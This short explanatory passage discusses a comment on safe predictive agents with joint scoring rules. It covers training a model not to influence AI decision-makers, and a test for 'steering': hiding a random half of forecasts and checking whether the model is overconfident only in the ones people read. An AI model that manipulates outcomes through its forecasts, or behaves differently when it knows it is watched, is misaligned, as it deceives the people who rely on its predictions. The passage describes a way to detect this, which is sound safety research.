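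A comment in *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* suggests including situations in early training where a model could influence simple AI decision-makers, so that it learns not to. According to the comment, the model might learn this only for those situations, though that would be a somewhat unnatural result.

A developer could test for steering by hiding a random half of a model's forecasts and telling the model in advance which ones people will read. In the opening example, a steering model would call some events certain in the forecasts people read, and only 80 per cent of those events would happen. An overconfident model could show the same pattern, but it would also be overconfident in the hidden forecasts.
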